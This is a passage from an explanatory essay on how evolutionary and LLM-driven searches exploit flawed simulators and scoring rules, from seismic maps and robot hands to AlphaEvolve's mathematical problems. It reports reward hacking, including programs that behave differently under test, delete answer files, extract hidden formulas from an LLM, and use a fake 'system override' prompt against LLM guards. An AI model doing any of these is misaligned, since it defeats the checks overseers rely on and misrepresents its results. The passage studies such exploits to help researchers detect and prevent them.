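Repetition may also affect images and simulated robots differently. A second patch of red stitching in an image leaves the first one intact, but a second leg changes a robot's weight and balance and may get in the way of the first. Photographs also contain many stripes, grids and other textures that CPPNs draw easily, so a network trained on photographs may be especially easy to fool with CPPN images. Simulator errors come from sources such as time steps and contact rules, which have no general connection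 with such patterns.

The retraining results may be more useful to people who build simulators. Researchers often repair a simulator after seeing how evolution exploits it, as Cheney and colleagues did when they raised the minimum size of their soft robots. If they have seen exploits from only one encoding, their repairs may block only the kinds that encoding tends to produce. Running a second encoding on the repaired simulator would be an easy way to look for exploits that the first rarely reaches.

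## Whether regular designs hide exploits from inspection

Researchers can repair a simulator or a scoring rule only after they notice that a design is exploiting it. A bias toward regular designs could make exploits harder to notice in three ways:

- A person may look at an exploit and judge it sound. The evidence for this would be inspectors who miss a larger share of known exploits when those exploits are regular.
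- An automatic check may pass it. The evidence would be a check that misses more known exploits from a generative encoding than from a direct one.
- A design may look orderly but work in a disorderly way. The evidence would be two designs that look alike but respond differently when someone alters them.

### Maps that an expert rejected on sight

Marc Schoenauer's search for underground rock layers produced chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and one look was enough to spot the exploit. Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues appear to have published the case first, in *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (1999). Schoenauer and Sebag describe how the encoding and the score worked in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*.

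In oil prospecting, a team sets off an explosion near the surface and records the echoes from below. To turn the echo times into depths, geologists need to know how fast sound travels through each part of the rock. The search therefore had to find a map of these speeds.

The genome was a list of points, each with a position and a speed. Every location on the map took the speed of the nearest point, which divided the map into blocks with straight edges. If a row of rock has one point at 1 km and another at 5 km, the boundary between their blocks lies halfway, at 3 km. Moving the second point to 7 km shifts the boundary to 4 km. Mutations moved, added, or removed points and changed their speeds. Crossover drew a random line across both parents' maps and swapped the points on one side.

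This encoding is close to a direct one, because each point sets the speed of one block, but it needs few numbers. Singh (2006), in *Application des algorithmes évolutionnaires à la détermination de modèles de vitesse*, gives the example of a 200 by 200 grid, which takes 40,000 numbers if every cell has its own gene but only a few dozen points in this encoding. Thirty points would take 90 numbers. The absurd maps therefore had fairly short descriptions, but nothing in the encoding related the speed of one block to the speed of the next.

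The score, called Semblance, used the speeds on the map to calculate where each echo came from. If the speeds are right, recordings made at different distances from the explosion place the same reflecting surface at the same depth. Semblance measures how well the recordings agree, but they can also agree when the speeds are wrong.

Suppose sound takes one second to travel down to a flat reflecting surface through uniform rock at 3 km/s. For recordings made fairly close to the explosion, the pattern of echo times depends mainly on this travel time and on an average speed v:

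v² = average of the squared speeds of the layers, weighted by the time spent in each

Suppose a map replaces the uniform rock with one layer at 3.97 km/s and another at 1.5 km/s, and sound spends half a second in each. The average of the squared speeds is (3.97² + 1.5²)/2, or about 9, so v is still 3 km/s. The recordings agree almost as well as they do with the true map, but they place the surface at a depth of about 2.7 km instead of 3 km. The slow layer is absurd for rock, because 1.5 km/s is the speed of sound in water. Splitting the fast layer in two and putting the slow one between the halves does not change the result. Schoenauer and Sebag mention this kind of sandwich as something common sense would exclude.

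The researchers had simulated the echoes from a known map, so they knew the right answer, yet some of the evolved maps scored better than the known one. According to Lehman and colleagues, the expert who saw the evolved maps said that "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data" could tell they were not a solution.

A more reliable score simulates the echoes that a map would produce and compares them with the recorded ones, but it takes much longer to compute. Schoenauer and Sebag alternated the two, using Semblance for five to ten generations and the slower comparison for two to five. This eliminated the absurd maps. In the best results, on part of the known map, the average error in speed was about 12%, and it was below 5% in three-quarters of the area. The error in the remaining quarter must then have averaged at least 33%:

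(12 − 0.75 × 5) / 0.25 = 33

A map can therefore stop looking absurd and still be badly wrong in places.

### Would a tidier encoding have passed?

The expert's objection may have been more about geology than irregularity. Schoenauer and Sebag note that experts know, for example, that speeds do not jump sharply between neighbouring blocks and that deep rock is not slow. A neat stack of flat layers can break both rules. An encoding that favoured flat layers might have produced exploits that fooled an untrained person, but a geologist could have rejected many of them.

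A wrong map is harder to spot if the encoding itself follows the rules of geology. Singh designed an encoding of this kind for mountain regions. The genome describes a stack of flat layers, a set of faults (cracks along which rock slides) and the distance the rock has slid along each fault. The program then simulates the deformation while preserving the thickness and length of the layers. The encoding is generative because a change to one sliding distance can displace and bend many layers at once. Every map it produces is "balanced", meaning it passes a standard test geologists use to decide whether a cross-section is plausible.

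Singh tested the encoding on an artificial target with five layers and three faults. The score compared the layer slopes and fault positions at the surface with those of the target. Some evolved maps were very similar to the target underground. Others fitted the surface data almost perfectly but had a visibly different structure below. The same thing happened with a seven-fault target, even though the score now also included measurements from a well.

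All the maps were balanced, so a geologist could not have picked out the wrong ones by checking for balance. Singh could identify them only by comparing the maps with the known target. This is fairly good evidence that a structured encoding can make wrong answers look right.

Singh's thesis is weaker evidence about exploits. Singh's score did not use Semblance, and Singh attributes the wrong maps to a lack of data. The surface data could not distinguish these maps from the correct one, but no flaw in the score favoured them, as one did in Schoenauer's case. Either kind of error would still be expensive for an oil company deciding where to drill.

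Singh also tried to evolve the shape of the layers and their speeds together, scoring each map on geological data and echoes. Experiments of more than 5,000 iterations produced no geologically meaningful results, so Singh returned to a grid of speeds and smoothed them along the direction of the layers. In *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, Singh, Duquet and colleagues (2008) report that adding similar knowledge, for example that speed increases with depth and changes slowly along a layer, made the search converge faster.

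Rules like these probably exclude many wrong maps, but they also remove the sharp jumps and slow deep blocks that made Schoenauer's maps easy to reject. Finding the wrong maps that remain requires a check that does not rely on those signs, such as drilling a well or simulating the echoes in full.

### What the inspector gets to see

Some regular exploits are obvious to an inspector who has the right information. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lenses are normally smooth and symmetric, so this one might have looked ordinary in a drawing without a scale, but anyone who knew its thickness would have seen the problem.

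Peter Krcah watched his pole-shaped creatures move and found that they somersaulted instead of jumping. A still picture would have shown that they were tall but not that they gained height by turning upside down.

A fair experiment has to give inspectors the same information about every design. If they watched videos of irregular robots but saw only pictures of regular ones, they would probably miss more exploits in the regular robots, even if regularity itself didn't make exploits harder to spot.

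These anecdotes also make exploits seem easier to detect than they are, because the collection could only include exploits that someone noticed. If exploits with regular designs escape notice more often, they will also be missing from the collection more often, so their absence is not reassuring.

### When an automatic check misses an exploit

An automatic check can fail for reasons unrelated to how a design looks. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying computer programs adapt to high mutation rates. He had to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever one mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent.

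Copying speeds stayed level at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. A program that copied itself quickly in the normal environment therefore appeared not to copy itself at all during the test.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. In response, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ten independent tests would have cut this chance to about 1 in 1,000, but a program that performed the tasks one time in 100 would still have passed all ten about 90% of the time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than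 its ancestors.

Regularity would matter more if a check judged designs by their form. Suppose a program rejects any robot whose body does not compress well, on the assumption that exploits are irregular. It would remove bodies that look like random noise but pass Krcah's static towers, which are about as compressible as a body can be. A check can also reject sound designs, as when the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on CPPN images rejected recognisable pictures in the same style. Both checks use style as a sign of whether a design is sound.

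Experimenters can also detect exploits by their scores, regardless of the designs' form. Schoenauer and Sebag knew that Semblance was misleading because some maps scored better than the correct one. Anyone with a known solution can automate this comparison, but it reveals only exploits that score higher than that solution, and it can't be used on a problem nobody has solved.

A search that succeeds unexpectedly fast can also be a sign of an exploit. Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. This made him suspect the simulator, without his having to judge whether the software looked reasonable. The programs were applying forces so large that the numbers became too big for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle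 landing.

### The same picture from two networks

A regular phenotype can also come from a process with no regularity. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* demonstrates this with a nearly symmetric picture of a skull that people bred from CPPNs on the Picbreeder website. The researchers rearranged the skull's CPPN into layers without changing what it computed, then made a second network with the same layout but random weights. They trained the second network by gradient descent to output the same colour at every point, until the two skulls looked identical.

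Each neuron in a CPPN gives a value at every point of the picture, so the researchers could display each neuron's output as a separate picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons produced an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides did not match until the final layer.

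The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a weight might open the mouth or reshape the whole skull while keeping it symmetric. Changing one weight made the skull wink, which broke the symmetry but left the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always distorted the two sides differently.

Two formulas for the same V-shaped curve show how this can happen. Let r(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

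unified: y = k × (r(x) + r(−x))

fractured: y = a × r(x) + b × r(−x)

If k, a and b are all 1, both formulas give y = |x|, and no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Raising k to 1.1 makes both sides of the V steeper by the same amount, but raising a to 1.1 makes only the right side steeper, which breaks the symmetry.

The researchers call a network's internal organisation a "unified factored representation" if it encodes each regularity once and keeps unrelated features separate. In a "fractured entangled representation", different parts of the network separately produce the same regularity, and changing one feature disturbs others. The formula with a and b is fractured but not entangled, because changing a has no effect on the left side. The trained skull network was both fractured and entangled.

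The researchers also looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, in case the trained network was orderly in a way that single neurons and weights do not reveal. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways. The paper shows only a selection of the weights, but the researchers have published the results for all of them.

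Both networks were CPPNs, so the encoding alone did not cause the difference. The way people bred the skull may explain it better. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and kept whatever they found interesting, which favoured CPPNs whose offspring varied in interesting ways. The researchers expect disorganised networks to be common whenever a search, including an evolutionary algorithm, pursues a single fixed goal. A robot that evolved for speed alone could therefore have a symmetric body even if its CPPN had no unified way of producing symmetry.

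### Later tests of unified networks

Two papers from 2026 tested whether the internal difference has practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* examines catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. The researchers trained networks on one part of a pattern, moving them toward a variation and back many times, then measured the error on the part left out of this training.

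For example, researchers could train a network for the V-shaped curve only on positive values of x, first making the slope steeper and then restoring it. A unified network can do this by raising and lowering k, which changes and restores both sides together. In an entangled network, each adjustment to the right side may disturb the left side in ways that restoring the right side's slope does not undo.

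Networks with unified representations forgot substantially less, both on this kind of curve and on pictures from Picbreeder. Teaching new networks to imitate the unified representations also reduced forgetting, which supports the idea that the representation caused the improvement. But a variation can break the unified representation if it is asymmetric or too far from the original pattern.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) developed a way to encourage such representations during ordinary training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first network's neurons, and trained the first network both to do its task well and to keep its activity easy to reconstruct. When they trained networks to draw a butterfly, this method produced nearly the same picture as ordinary training alone, but with more regular patterns inside the network.

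They also measured how quickly a network learned division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. An ordinary network learned the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve at least 99% of new ones. For tens of thousands of steps in between, it answered the training examples almost perfectly but got nearly all the new ones wrong.

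With the second network's help, the first reached 99% in about one-twelfth as many steps, comparing the median runs out of eight. Both versions used weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. Without weight decay, the method cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100.

In the arithmetic example, testing a network's outputs more thoroughly, on new division problems, is enough to show whether it has learned the rule. With the skull, the researchers had already compared the networks' outputs at every point in the picture, so they could find the difference only by examining the networks' internals or altering them.

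None of these experiments is about exploits. The trained skull is the picture the researchers asked for, and it would earn the same score as the evolved one. The results do show that inspectors cannot infer from a phenotype's symmetry that a single shared instruction produced it, or that its mutants will also be symmetric. Whether a design is an exploit depends instead on how it earns its score from the evaluator.

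Researchers can also make small changes to the simulator to help identify exploits. A walking robot that depends on an error in simulated ground contact may stop moving when they shorten the time step, even if its body is symmetric, while a robot that walks properly should move at about the same speed.

### Taking designs out of the simulator

Building the robot is a stricter test, because its physical speed does not depend on how convincing it looked on a screen. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2011) avoided simulation in *Evolving Robot Gaits in Hardware* and tested every gait on a four-legged robot called QuadraTot. HyperNEAT produced faster gaits than methods that adjusted the settings of a ready-made pattern of movement, and its best gait was nearly nine times as fast as one designed by hand.

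In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (2013), Lee, Yosinski and colleagues evolved gaits for the same robot, QuadraTot, in simulation and then transferred them to the physical robot. These were the fastest gaits yet recorded on QuadraTot, and they beat those from a simpler encoding. The success of HyperNEAT's gaits therefore did not depend on simulator errors. But people had tuned the simpler encoding to produce regular movement too, so the comparison does not show whether irregular gaits would have lost more speed in the transfer.

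More recently, *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolved robot hands without specifying the number, shape or position of the fingers. Each hand has a central body and up to five chains of segments, with up to 25 joints in total. Describing the largest hands directly would take 339 numbers, 39 for the central body and 12 for each of the 25 segments.

The genome is 32 numbers, which a neural network turns into a body one part at a time. The encoding is generative but, unlike a CPPN, it gets its bias from the two million example bodies that Guo and colleagues used to train the network. A grammar blocks any choice that would leave the description incomplete or invalid. Later steps reject bodies that have no room for their motors and cut away material that would make neighbouring segments collide.

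Every hand that passes these checks looks like something a workshop could build. But the checks only cover construction, so a hand that passes may still perform worse in reality than in simulation.

Guo and colleagues also compared several versions of the encoding, using a smaller set of 200,000 example bodies and three runs for each version. The main version was trained to give similar bodies similar genomes, which increases locality. Without this part of the training, the best hands were significantly worse at turning objects. A common alternative, the variational autoencoder, often produced the wrong number of fingers and joints, and searches with it soon got stuck. All the versions were generative, so the experiment shows the value of locality but not whether a direct encoding would have led to more exploits.

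### Why a drop in performance does not prove an exploit

The table compares three of the evolved hands in simulation and in reality. Guo and colleagues built them from 3D-printed parts and used controllers trained entirely in simulation.

| Task | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Turning objects | 3.66 rad/s | 1.39 rad/s on average |
| Picking up objects | 99% success | About 80% success |
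| Pulling a cube out of a pipe | Success in every trial | Equally successful |

The first hand turned objects at about 35 revolutions per minute in simulation and 13 in reality, a fall of 62%. A simulator exploit could explain the drop, but more ordinary causes could also slow a sound design. The physical objects were new to the hand and weighed between 16 and 687 grams, and friction or motor response may have differed slightly from the simulation.

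The other hands came from the same encoding and lost much less, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the task. Turning an object requires the fingers to make and break contact repeatedly, and the simulation can be slightly wrong about each contact. Pulling a cube out of a pipe may tolerate more error.

Hands that did not evolve also performed worse in reality than in simulation. Guo and colleagues trained a controller for an existing hand modelled on the human one. The hand turned objects at 2.09 rad/s in simulation but failed to turn any of the new objects in reality. Evolution had not shaped this hand to suit the simulator, so an exploit in its body cannot explain the failure, although the controller could have learned to rely on a simulator error.

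Comparing a design's drop in speed with those of other designs is more informative than looking at the drop alone. Suppose the simulator overstates friction, and this doubles every hand's speed. Two sound hands with simulated speeds of 4 and 3 rad/s would then reach 2 and 1.5 rad/s in reality. If a third hand also reached 4 rad/s in simulation but only 0.2 in reality, it probably depended on some additional error. To confirm this, researchers could correct the suspected error in the simulator and see whether the third hand loses its advantage in simulation too.

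By this standard, the evolved hand does not stand out as an exploit. It kept 38% of its simulated speed in reality, while the best hand from an earlier project kept 22%, falling from 3.3 rad/s to 0.74. The two projects trained their controllers differently, so the comparison is rough. Guo and colleagues had also varied the simulated physics during the final stage of training, which makes it harder for a controller to depend on one exact setting.

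Appearance would have been a poor guide to which hand worked best. The hand in the table had two working fingers and a stump that did nothing. Another evolved hand used all four of its fingers and turned cubes at 1.78 rad/s, but it failed with every other test object. Someone choosing from pictures might well have preferred this hand, or the one that looked human.

Physical trials can expose simulator exploits but not fitness loopholes, such as the one used by the robot that stands still and unfolds a long arm. Reeve's four-legged robots might also have shuffled on their knees as fast in a laboratory as in the simulation.

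## The encoding as an unwritten specification

Experimenters write a fitness function to describe what they want, but the encoding also affects which designs evolve. In Sims' encoding, every body part attaches to another, so a heap of loose parts cannot evolve, and Sims never had to write a rule against it. The encoding therefore works like an unwritten part of the specification, excluding some designs and making others rare whatever the fitness function rewards.

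The argument for relying on the encoding is that some requirements are easier to build in than to score. Suppose an experimenter uses the direct encoding of the 8 by 8 grid and subtracts points for every loose piece. With a small penalty, a fast robot with a few loose pieces may still win, but with a large one, almost every random body scores very low and the search gets little guidance about which ones move well. An encoding that builds only connected bodies makes the penalty unnecessary.

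An encoding may also exclude bad designs that nobody has thought of. Lehman and colleagues observe that fitness functions often leave out knowledge that experts take for granted, because nobody imagined a solution absurd enough to need a penalty. An encoding modelled on sound designs may never produce such a solution.

In *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey methods that design a robot's body and controller together. They leave explicit constraints out of their formulas and treat them as part of the set of possible designs. They do this only to simplify the notation, but it shows how easily a requirement can go unstated.

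### Weaknesses of an unwritten preference

Experimenters seldom write down what their encoding favours, so nobody can check whether they wanted that bias. A density filter is an exception, because readers can tell from its radius roughly how small a feature can be. But Clune and his colleagues did not intend that the leg moving out of step would nearly always be the one whose neurons were in the last row.

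An encoding can also permit something by accident. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that chose its moves through an exponential function, which let it choose squares at a wide range of distances. If the function is e^u, for instance, raising u from 3 to 14 moves the chosen square from 20 squares away to 1.2 million. Evolution produced very distant moves, which won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

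Another weakness is that strong selection can overcome a bias. Suppose a long search ends on each genome with a probability proportional to e^(βf), where f is the score and β is the strength of selection. A share P(x) of all genomes builds phenotype x, so the chance of ending on x is proportional to:

P(x) × e^(βf(x)) = e^(β × (f(x) + ln P(x)/β))

The encoding then has the same effect as adding ln P(x)/β to the score. If an exploit is 1,000 times rarer than a sound walker, the encoding lowers its score by 6.9/β relative to the walker's, because ln 1,000 is 6.9. With speed in cm/s and β = 1, the exploit has to be 6.9 cm/s faster to be equally likely. With β = 10, it has to be only 0.69 cm/s faster. If the encoding cannot build the exploit at all, selection cannot produce it, however strong it is.

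Real searches often stop long before they reach this state, so a bias can last a whole run, as it did when HyperNEAT failed to correct a few odd weights. HybrID removes most of the bias partway through by switching to a direct encoding.

Regular form is also a poor guide to whether a design works as intended, since Krcah's towers were simple and checkerboards are perfectly regular. Even a strict limit may not produce the behaviour the experimenter intended. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues in which a robot arm had to move a small box around a table. The researchers disabled the commands to open and close the gripper, expecting the arm to push the box clumsily. The search instead found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart, so that they held the box firmly.

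### Three responses to one exploit

Suppose an experimenter evolves robots to drag a sled and scores them by how hard they pull. Each robot weighs 10 newtons (about 1 kg), and each foot can grip with a force of at most half the weight it carries. A real robot can then pull with at most 5 newtons, no matter how many feet it has.

The simulator mistakenly gives any foot that touches the ground a grip of at least 1 newton, even if the foot carries almost no weight. A robot with 40 tiny feet therefore pulls with 40 newtons. This exploit is very regular, and in an encoding like Sims', a single mutation to a recursive limit could add many of the feet.

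The experimenter could change the encoding to allow at most four feet, change the fitness function to subtract 1 newton for every foot beyond four, or repair the simulator by removing the minimum grip. The table shows the resulting scores for three robots.

| Response | Four feet sharing the weight | Forty feet sharing the weight | Four feet, nearly all weight on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 40 | 8 |
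| Change the encoding | 5 | Cannot evolve | 8 |
| Change the fitness function | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Repair the simulator | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The limit of four feet takes a minute to program and adds no computing time. It removes the robot with 40 feet, but a robot with four can still exploit the mistake. It can put nearly all its weight on one foot, which grips with 5 newtons, and gain another 3 newtons by touching the ground lightly with the others. The limit also excludes every sound robot with more than four feet, including any that would do well on soft ground. Someone who reuses the code years later may not know why the limit is there.

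The penalty leaves robots with many feet in the search, and anyone who reads the fitness function can see the penalty. It has to be large enough, because at half a newton per extra foot, the robot with 40 feet would still score 22. The penalty also puts a sound robot with six feet at a disadvantage. The mistake raises its pull from 5 to 6, and the penalty then lowers its score to 4, so it can beat a similar robot with four feet only if its extra feet bring some other benefit worth more than 1 newton. Neither the penalty nor the limit does anything about the robot that stands on one foot.

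Only the repair removes the false advantage from every robot, but it does not close loopholes in the fitness function. If the score is the strongest pull at any instant, a robot that throws itself backward and jerks the rope can still score well without dragging the sled anywhere. The repair may also slow the simulation. Perhaps a programmer added the minimum grip to stop lightly loaded feet from jittering, and removing it requires time steps a tenth as long. A ten-hour run would then take about 100 hours.

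Repairing the simulator is usually the best choice when the experimenter can find the error and has enough computing time. A limit in the encoding is a reasonable substitute if the excluded designs are unwanted anyway. Experimenters can also combine the responses, as Cheney and colleagues did when they corrected the ground contact and raised the minimum size of a robot.

### What a restriction might have prevented

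Some restrictions exclude little of value. The grammar that Guo and colleagues used for robot hands blocked incomplete and invalid descriptions, which nobody could have built. Other restrictions would have prevented results that researchers welcomed. Lehman and colleagues list a robot that walked on its elbows and Thompson's circuit among valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected.

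Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They first used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect many different gaits. The algorithm grouped gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait it found in each group. If each foot's fraction falls into one of five ranges, there are 5^6, or 15,625, possible groups.

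One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, which the team thought was impossible. The search found a gait for it in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot could start on its feet because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

A bias toward regular gaits would probably not have prevented this, since six legs can move in a repeating pattern just as well upside down. Limiting the joints so that the robot could not turn over would have prevented it, as would the rule Clune and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, which ended a trial if anything but a lower leg touched the ground.

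Excluding the gait would have worked against Cully's purpose, because a robot with damaged feet may need another way to move, though a robot that carries a camera on its back would lose nothing. With MAP-Elites, the experimenter doesn't need to restrict the search here, because they can keep every gait in the collection and leave out the unsuitable ones when choosing what to run on the physical robot.

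Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell two frequencies apart on a reconfigurable chip, whose wiring can be changed by software. He had a perfect solution after 5,000 generations, but it depended on the quirks of that one chip and the temperature of the lab. Parts of the circuit that looked disconnected apparently helped through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. Thompson could not remove this dependence by repairing a simulator, because the circuit's score came from a physical chip.

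A different encoding might have prevented this. Before each test, it could have switched off every part not connected to the output, much as Kriegman and colleagues discarded loose pieces of their soft robots. That would have excluded help from disconnected parts but not every other quirk of the chip. A stricter encoding could have made all parts change state together on the tick of a shared clock, as most digital circuits do. Small timing differences between chips would then have mattered much less, but the search could not have found any circuit that works without a clock.

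Thompson could also have scored each circuit on several chips at several temperatures. Three chips and three temperatures would mean nine tests per circuit instead of one. The extra tests would penalise circuits that depend on one chip but still allow unusual circuits that work on all of them. Any of these changes would matter little to a manufacturer but would remove the main result for a researcher who wanted to know what evolution can do with a physical material.

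### Programs that build the solution

In some recent systems the genome is a computer program, and the phenotype is whatever the program constructs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, replaces the mutation operator with a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text and code. It starts with a simple program, uses the LLM to generate altered versions, runs each one, scores the result and builds on the programs that do well.

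One of its tasks was to find large cap sets. The points are the 3^8, or 6,561, lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in each position, their numbers are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line. A direct encoding needs 6,561 genes, one for each point. A program can instead use the rule "include every point that contains no 2". This gives 256 points with no line among them, because three numbers chosen from 0 and 1 can never all be different.

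One line of such a program affects thousands of points, so program search uses a generative encoding. It can still produce irregular objects, because a program can list every point, just as an L-system can list every command. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch found cap sets that beat the best known results.

FunSearch rested on the idea that searching over programs favours concise solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, make the same case for its successor, AlphaEvolve. They argue that short programs can describe many of the best mathematical objects, while countless messy objects that are only locally optimal may have no simple program. They say that this "might" help a search, but do not measure the effect.

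The LLM also favours what is familiar. When Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a classical inequality whose best function is a Gaussian, it proposed a Gaussian immediately or within two rounds. They attribute this to the LLM recognising the problem. Nobody can write down everything such an encoding favours, because its preferences come from all the text the LLM was trained on.

But experimenters can write some preferences into the instructions. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to choose as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. The best known solution had 110 points, and earlier researchers had tried for months to find one with 112. Georgiev and colleagues advised the LLM that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetric, perhaps with an off-centre axis, and had most of its points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a solution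 with 112 points after a few days.

### Evolving a construction or a search

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two main ways. In one, called "search mode", they evolved programs that search for a good object. They used this mode when they needed only the object and not an understanding of how the program found it. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. The LLM is slow and expensive, and search mode makes better use of it because each new program can test millions of candidates by itself.

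AlphaEvolve's "generalizer mode" is used to find a rule for problems of every size. The program has to construct an object for any size n, and its score is an average over many values of n. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems and matched them on 36.

Search mode loses much of the bias toward regular objects. It produced a highly irregular step function with 50,000 steps, and a set of overlapping triangles that covered less area than a well-known construction but lacked its self-similar pattern. A short program can produce such objects by searching extensively, so a concise genome no longer implies a regular-looking phenotype.

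Generalizer mode rewards reuse more strongly, since a list of numbers stored for one size is useless for the others. But a program may still work well only on the sizes the experimenters test. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, they scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. One program was optimal for all of those grids but inconsistent for other sizes.

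### Loopholes in mathematical scores

Papers and programs in this field provide clear examples of exploits, because mathematicians can often prove that a score is impossible. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve proposed functions directly, and a scoring program estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to score impossibly well, and searching over programs did not prevent this.

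A short formula can also make such an estimate wrong. Suppose the scoring program measures a curve's height at every multiple of 0.01 and treats the height as constant until the next measurement. The function cos²(100πx) equals 1 at every measured point, but its average is 1/2, so the estimated area is twice the real one.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to bounded functions made of steps of fixed width. If the measurements line up with the steps, the estimated area is exact. Unlike the limit on feet, this change to the encoding can leave no error to exploit, because the scoring program is correct for every function the search can reach. It also seems to sacrifice little, since the same restriction led to improvements on the best known results for several related problems.

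Another restriction more clearly excluded possible solutions. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, ordinary computer arithmetic cannot reliably determine whether a point lies exactly on a line. The team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which a computer can check exactly. They noted that some arrangements cannot fit on such a grid, so the search could not find them.

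In other cases they repaired the score. One task involved graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined. The goal was to find the smallest possible share of triangles for every possible share of joined pairs. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of joined pairs, connected the results with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

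With two equal groups and links only between groups, half of all pairs are joined and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, two-thirds of pairs are joined and two-ninths of triples form triangles. Halfway between, at 7/12 of pairs, the straight line between these two cases gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its graphs to exploit such gaps, and its area was smaller than the proven minimum.

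The repaired score never uses a triangle share lower than the graphs prove possible. Removing links cannot create triangles, and adding a small share of links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the share of links added. In the example, the two graphs therefore prove only that the minimum at 7/12 is at most 0.222. This is well above the true value, but more graphs narrow the gap, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

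Tao's (2025) blog post *math discovery at scale* describes a loophole in a search for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The scoring program treated distances as equal if they matched to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. The repaired score divides the error by the square of the shortest side. If the shortest side shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the same error counts 10,000 times as much. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

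The "moving sofa" problem is closer to a physics simulation. It asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the movement as a list of positions, so a shape could have cut through the wall between one position and the next. To prevent this, the team counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this strict method gave a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below the estimate of 1.84 for the same shape. The best earlier design had an estimated volume of 1.77.

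Programs can also interfere with the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues recount a software-repair experiment in which one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it and its competitors then all received perfect scores. Georgiev and colleagues set up a guessing game in which programs could question a cheap LLM about a hidden function. Some programs evolved questions that led the LLM to reveal the formula. The researchers then limited the LLM's answers to "yes" or "no", which made the leak harder to exploit, but the answers were still sometimes wrong.

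The text of a program can make an exploit easier to notice. In another test, cheap LLMs played the guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. A logically perfect strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. AlphaEvolve eventually earned the full amount with a fake "system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth, and it had described this plan as an attack on the simulation. Programs from search mode are harder to read, but people can still check the objects they produce. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that such work needs either a computer check of correctness or an expert to certify it.

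Reliable checks take effort and computing time. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring program that was open to exploits with a slower one that used exact fractions. Preparing a problem usually took them no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.
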